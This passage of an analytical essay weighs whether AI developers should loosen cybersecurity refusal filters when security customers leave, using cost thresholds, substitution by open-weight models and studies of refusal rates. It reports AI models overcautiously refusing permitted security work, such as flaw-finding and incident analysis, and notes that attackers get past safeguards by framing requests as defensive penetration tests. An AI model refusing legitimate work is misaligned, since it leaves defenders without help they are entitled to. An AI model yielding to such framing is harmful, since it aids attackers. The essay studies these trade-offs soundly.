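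A developer may be able to learn something about the effect of refusals without randomising them. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook deletes some comments automatically when a classifier's score passes a threshold, so the researchers compared what happened after comments that scored just above it and just below it. These comments were nearly alike, but those above the threshold were much more likely to be deleted. Users whose comments Facebook deleted posted less for a while and then gradually returned to their usual rate, but they still broke the rules less often than before.

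An AI developer could likewise follow customers whose requests scored just above and just below its threshold, and compare how much security work each group sent over the next month. This would expose nobody to extra risk, but it would measure the effect of refusals only for borderline requests. The exploit-filled logs that Hugging Face submitted probably scored far above the threshold. The Facebook result is a reason to track customers for longer than a month, since those who cut back after a refusal may return.

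### Who could check the figures?

Government institutes are obvious candidates because they already test safeguards. Anthropic works with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and says the US centre tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the stricter ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This finding doesn't show whether the safeguards wrongly refuse requests, but the institutes could test that by running a set of legitimate security requests through them. The US centre might not be the ideal judge of excessive caution, because it is part of the Commerce Department and the US government had just taken the model offline for being too permissive.

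Outside researchers can do some of this without permission. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly tested OpenAI and DeepSeek models on more than 400 social issues and could detect policy changes that the companies hadn't announced. Researchers could similarly send a fixed set of harmless security requests every week to help date changes for a before-and-after comparison. They would have to watch for refusals with other causes. For example, GPT-4.1 sometimes declined to repeat a passage because it was too long, and its wording matched the study's list of refusal phrases.

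Neither group would see which customers left. An auditor needs spending records for that, and some of the best records may soon belong to customers. Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards partly with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Anthropic says eight of the center's members worked on the design. Such a group could pool its members' refusal counts without revealing any requests. But Help Net Security notes that the customers who advised Anthropic were a self-selected group of large buyers, so an auditor could learn little from their figures about a five-person penetration testing firm.

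An independent auditor with confidential access to the developer's records could cover small customers too. The developer should agree with the auditor beforehand on what counts as a sharp cut in spending, which months to compare and which customers belong in each group. Otherwise the developer could try several reasonable definitions and publish the estimate it preferred. It might want a low estimate to reassure customers, or a high one to convince a government that its safeguards are strict.

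## How much should a departure count against the caution that caused it?

Even if a developer knows that a security team left because of refusals, and not price, data rules or anything else, it still has to decide whether to loosen the safeguard that caused them. The departure shows that the safeguard hurt a customer, but any safeguard strict enough to stop attackers will hurt some customers.

### Why a departure should count

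A good test can find overcaution before any customers leave. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 pieces of software with known flaws. In separate sessions, each model was asked to find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept, and write an exploit that did real damage, such as stealing data. Security experts rated how much work it would take to turn each proof of concept into an attack. The researchers counted the explanations and the less dangerous proofs of concept as safe requests, and the rest as risky.

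Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Nearly all the safe requests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused were for proofs of concept, which OpenAI may well have meant to block. More worryingly, the published figures imply that Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half of the requests to find a flaw in source code. However, the researchers counted a fallback to Opus 5 as a refusal, so a real customer would often have got a weaker answer rather than none.

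The test doesn't show whether the weaker answer was good enough. A security team that gets that answer and still spends two weeks setting up another model evidently didn't find it good enough.

Departures also deserve weight because of who bears the loss. Cisco Talos calls the time security teams lose to refusals a "safety penalty", and points out that attackers don't face it. The team's clients may also be harmed. Suppose a refusal wastes $2,000 of an analyst's time, and the delay adds a 10% chance that an intruder copies records worth $50,000 to the people in them. Adding that expected loss of $5,000 brings *C*, the full cost of the refusal, to $7,000. If *H*, the harm from answering an attacker, is $10 million, the threshold for blocking rises from a 1 in 5,001 chance of harm to about 1 in 1,430.

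### The substitution argument

A refusal prevents harm only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. If the attacker switches to an unrestricted open-weight model that works as well, the refusal achieves little, and the developer can no longer see what the attacker is doing.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, makes a sweeping version of this argument in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. He considers all attempts at control "futile", including blocks on certain kinds of question, because most don't apply abroad or to models that people run themselves. He also argues that any American lead is worth only a few months and that blocking security research helps attackers. When he asked Fable 5 to edit the essay, the safeguards passed the work to a weaker model because of the essay's topic.

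According to Cisco Talos, hosted models used to be so far ahead of open-weight models that they were worth using despite their refusals. Since then, open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while the newest hosted models have stricter filters.

If Talos is right, departures will become more common, but each will be weaker evidence of harm. In the earlier example, a company left only if refusals cost it more than $150,000 a year, and $100,000 of that threshold came from the model's lead over its nearest rival. If the rival improves until that lead is worth only $10,000, the company will leave once refusals cost it more than $60,000 a year.

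The effect on the threshold can be large, because *H* includes only the harm that an attacker couldn't have done anyway. If the attacker could have done nine-tenths of a $10 million harm anyway, *H* falls to $1 million. With *C* at $2,000, the threshold rises from 1 in 5,001 to 1 in 501. When *H* is $10 million, a request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful has an expected harm of $10,000, and the developer should refuse it. When *H* is $1 million, the expected harm is $1,000, and the developer should answer.

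If *f* is the fraction of the harm available elsewhere, the threshold is

*C* / (*C* + (1 − *f*)*H*).

| Share of the harm available elsewhere | Remaining *H* | Block if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 1 in 5,001 |
| 50% | $5 million | 1 in 2,501 |
| 90% | $1 million | 1 in 501 |
| 99% | $100,000 | 1 in 51 |
| All of it | $0 | Never block |

Raising *f* from 0% to 50% only doubles the threshold, but raising it from 90% to 99% increases it almost tenfold. So two people who both think open-weight models are nearly as useful to attackers as hosted ones can still disagree greatly about how strict a filter should be. If controls are futile, *f* is 100%, and every refusal of a legitimate request is a loss with no safety benefit.

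An *f* of 90% is already a demanding assumption. It requires, for example, that 95% of refused attackers switch to another model and do 95% as much damage with it. If only 80% switch and they do 60% as much damage, *f* is 48% and the threshold is 1 in 2,601.

### How good are the substitutes?

The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused between zero and ten of 1,290 requests. They succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check, so an attacker whom Claude refuses can use one of them instead. But the flaws they had to exploit were already public, and the models received a description of each one first. Their success is weaker evidence that they could break into a well-defended system through a flaw nobody has found.

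Another experiment is closer to a real attack. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 of computing. A hosted model that refuses the same task would now stop only attackers who don't know about GLM-5.3 or can't use it.

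The best hosted models are still ahead of open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared them in the summer of 2026. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, but it used a different measure, so the two results don't show that the gap has widened again.

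Schneier relied partly on Kimi K3, claiming that its performance rivals that of its American competitors. That claim was wrong for serious attacks. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

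Schneier's claim was closer to the truth by September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could in April. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers published this through Anthropic, which benefits when people see a free competitor as dangerous, but the finding also weakens Anthropic's case for refusing anything GLM-5.3 can do.

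Hosted models then moved ahead again. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a well-secured simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model only months earlier, never broke in.

So *f* is high for tasks that GLM-5.3 does well and low for tasks that only the newest hosted models can do. A developer should decide what to refuse task by task, and expect its reason for each refusal to weaken within about half a year. Even a short delay can be valuable, because it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get an unrestricted model that can exploit them.

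Some people doubt that *H* was ever very large. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. His evidence was that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of critical vulnerabilities followed in October. Lambert still largely stands by the claim, but he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

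Whether the release of GLM-5.3 causes little damage or a lot, the result will favour looser filters on hosted models for the tasks GLM-5.3 can do. If it causes little, *H* was small all along. If it causes a lot, refusals by other models evidently can't prevent that damage. But serious damage would also be a strong reason to stay strict about whatever the next hosted model can do.

A departure can help to estimate *f* because the replacement's performance is quite good evidence of what attackers can do, although the decision to leave is poor evidence. If a penetration testing firm moves its exploit writing to GLM-5.3 and gets equally good exploits, attackers can get them too. If the firm's exploits get worse, the hosted model was offering something scarce, and refusing may have protected people. So the more a customer loses by switching, the more reason the developer has to value the lost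 work and to worry about who else wants the same capability.

### Who finds it easier to switch?

Honest customers can also use open-weight models, which lowers *C*. If they can recover 90% of what a refusal costs them, *C* falls from $2,000 to $200, and with *H* at $1 million, the threshold returns to 1 in 5,001. The substitution argument supports loosening a filter only if attackers can replace a hosted model more easily than defenders can.

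Cisco Talos says that when developers banned state-sponsored attackers, the attackers moved to models on their own machines, which most security teams couldn't easily do. Attackers can also choose when to switch, while a defender may discover on the night of a break-in that its model won't help.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, who argues against releasing dangerous abilities openly on the grounds that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Once a model has been released openly, though, the same difference in speed means that refusals by hosted models delay the hospital longer than the gang.

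However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. That is a good reason to think refusals stop casual misuse, but a weaker one when a model has hardly any safeguards to remove. CAISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, already allowed help with developing exploits.

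Casual misuse probably doesn't cause most of the damage either. Linder and colleagues argue that a small number of very capable attackers do a disproportionate share of the harm, while the benefits of helping defenders are spread over many users. These attackers are the most able to run their own models, but they would also gain the most from the newest hosted models, so the safeguards on those models may still be very valuable.

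### Does it help to keep attackers in view?

Suppose an attacker would do $10 million of damage with a hosted model and $9 million with an open-weight one. If the hosted model's developer would detect and stop the attack 15% of the time, the expected damage from the hosted model is $8.5 million. Refusing the attacker, who would then switch to the open-weight model, would raise the expected damage by $500,000.

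This is an advantage of hosted models. AISI notes that monitoring and bans require control over access to a model, which a developer permanently gives up when it publishes the weights. But the conclusion depends on the 15%. At 5%, the expected damage from helping is $9.5 million, and refusing is better. An attacker capable of doing that much damage might also spread the work over several accounts, which would make detection harder.

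A developer can refuse a request and still log it, look at the rest of the account and warn a likely victim. If the attacker then leaves, the developer won't see their later requests. That loss of visibility is a good reason to answer borderline questions and watch for patterns, but not to write someone an exploit.

### Will defenders turn to Chinese models?

Hugging Face's move to GLM-5.2 made this an argument about national competition. Aaj TV's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, reports fears that American safeguards could drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Schneier says the last thing Americans want is for "artificially hobbled" US models to push defenders to Chinese ones. Andrew Ng, in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, quotes the investor David Sacks, who sees no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models readily perform.

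The fear of customers leaving combines lost sales with lost security. If a bank downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it on its own computers, an American company loses some income, but the bank may be just as well protected. The switch alone is not evidence that the American model's safeguard was too strict. The loss is more serious if the bank's only alternative is a model it doesn't trust or can't legally use. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden weaknesses, but warns that a ban on them would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help.

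A government that bans Chinese models therefore raises *C* for every refusal by an American model. American developers can respond without loosening the filters for everyone. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird quoted by Reuters, wants them to give different users different levels of access, as the verified access programmes already try to do.

### Customers don't pay for misuse

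Customers count only their own losses, so they can all wrongly conclude that a filter is too strict. Suppose a filter's refusals cost 1,000 customers $2,000 each a year, or $2 million in total. If the filter also prevents one $10 million attack every four years, it saves an average of $2.5 million a year. Removing it would make every customer better off but leave society as a whole $500,000 a year worse off.

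The best reply is that refusals slow defence, which also harms people who aren't customers. A developer that counts the victims of misuse should count these people too. If delays at 100 of the 1,000 companies cost each company's clients a total of $7,500, the filter's cost rises to $2.75 million a year and it is no longer worth having.

Some customers who leave are the people the safeguard was meant to stop. Cisco Talos treats state-sponsored attackers' switch to other models as proof that the bans failed, but the attackers may have ended up with weaker models, in which case the bans partly worked.

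A developer can't always tell attackers from defenders by what they say. Reuters reports that in recent AI-enabled breaches, attackers convinced models that the work was legitimate and defensive. Saebo and colleagues tested this tactic by starting each request with a respectable purpose, such as a penetration test for a client. On a smaller set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of the risky requests without a stated purpose and as few as 20.8% with one. Opus 5.5 refused all of them even with a stated purpose.

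Attackers can also post angry complaints about overcautious safeguards, so a developer has good reason to discount anonymous ones. That concern doesn't apply to a well-known security company that says which task it moved and why, because the developer can easily check who it is.

### Why lost revenue isn't the social cost

Suppose a company pays a developer $120,000 a year to use its AI model for malware analysis, then moves the work to an open-weight model after repeated refusals from the developer's model. The developer saves the $50,000 it spent running the model for that customer, so its profit falls by $70,000. The company now spends the $120,000 on its own hardware and staff. Its analysis is slightly slower, which costs it $15,000 a year.

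The developer's revenue has fallen by $120,000, but most of that isn't a loss to society. The social cost is the $15,000 of slower work plus any extra resources the new arrangement uses. If running the open-weight model takes $60,000 of hardware and labour, compared with $50,000 for the developer's model, and the remaining $60,000 is profit for the company's new suppliers, the extra resources come to $10,000 and the social cost is $25,000.

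A developer's lost revenue can understate or overstate the harm done by caution. A small hospital that can't switch may lose $80,000 of work to refusals and keep paying its subscription, so the developer loses nothing. If a criminal gang cancels over refusals, the developer loses revenue while everyone else benefits.

Kireyev measured a similar private loss, the fall in users' activity after a refusal. The estimates cover only prompts that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky. Some users who stopped had presumably asked for things the model should have refused, so an app's lost activity may benefit the public.

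### The danger of tuning safeguards to revenue

A developer that sets its filter by revenue will give too little weight to harm it doesn't pay for. If a $10 million attack would cost it $200,000 in lawsuits and bad publicity, and each wrongful refusal costs it $100 in expected profit, its private threshold is 1 in 2,001. With *C* at $2,000, the right threshold for society is 1 in 5,001, so the developer would answer some requests that it should refuse.

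The developer's private threshold could also be too strict. If the refused customers are students who pay almost nothing, a wrongful refusal might cost the developer only $20, which would put the threshold at 1 in 10,001. A developer has a financial incentive to loosen its filter for large customers who can leave and to neglect small ones who can't, whatever their work is worth.

Looser filters can also look safe for years. For example, a change that brings in $2 million a year but adds a 5% annual chance of a $100 million attack has an expected cost of $5 million a year, more than the revenue it adds. But there is a 77% chance that no such attack happens in the first five years. In that case, the sales team could point to $10 million of extra revenue while the safety team would have no losses to point to, and each year without an attack would make further loosening easier to defend.

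Commercial pressure can be useful. Anthropic changed how it stored customers' data in response to their pressure while keeping its monitoring in place, and a developer that ignored its customers might never have found that solution. The pressure becomes dangerous when the same people estimate both lost sales and the risk. A developer can reduce that danger by using departures only to estimate *C*, or the quality of substitutes, and leaving the estimate of *H* to staff whose pay doesn't depend on sales.

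### Which evidence should count most?

Evidence deserves more weight when it shows that a particular refusal was wrong and when it is hard to fake. That suggests the following order, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Why it belongs there | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A logged refusal of work the policy allows | The developer can see the mistake under its own rules, whatever the customer claims | One mistake doesn't show how common such mistakes are |
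| A documented replacement | The customer paid to move a known task, and the result shows what substitutes can do | The customer may have wanted a cheaper or more private model anyway |
| An exit interview | The customer can explain what happened and what else mattered | People misremember, or bargain for better terms |
| A public complaint | It may reveal a kind of task that nobody tested | It costs almost nothing, and attackers can complain too |
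| Total customer losses | A sudden change may be worth investigating | Every other reason for leaving is mixed in |

This ranking of the evidence depends on the policy being right. If a customer thinks the policy itself is too strict, a log can't show that the model refused allowed work, because the developer intended the refusal. The best evidence is then a documented replacement, especially if an ordinary open-weight model did the job well.

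Several pieces of weak evidence don't necessarily add up to strong evidence, because they may not be independent. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a filter is too strict, and a complaint is 1.5 times as likely if the filter is too strict as if it isn't. One complaint should raise the developer's estimate to 60%. Five independent complaints should raise it to 88%, but five people repeating the same viral post should leave it close to 60%.

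Hugging Face's case ranks high on this list. Anthropic's policy allows the analysis that, according to Hugging Face, the safeguards blocked. The providers can check this account against any logs they still have, and a match would be the strongest kind of evidence. Hugging Face also documented the replacement and gave the providers its reasons without waiting to be asked.

A developer that tracked only customer losses or revenue would have missed one of the best-documented mistakes of the year, since Hugging Face isn't known to have closed an account.

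The replacement also shows that *H* was probably low for this task. In tests by AISI and CAISI, GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. If a model that far behind could work through the attacker's log in hours, refusing the same analysis on Opus or Fable kept very little from criminals.

Anthropic therefore has good reason to fix the classifier for incident response, even if it lost no money over the refusals. The case gives it almost no reason to let strangers use Fable to write exploits, because Hugging Face didn't need the models to do that. One case also isn't enough to estimate how often the classifier makes this mistake.
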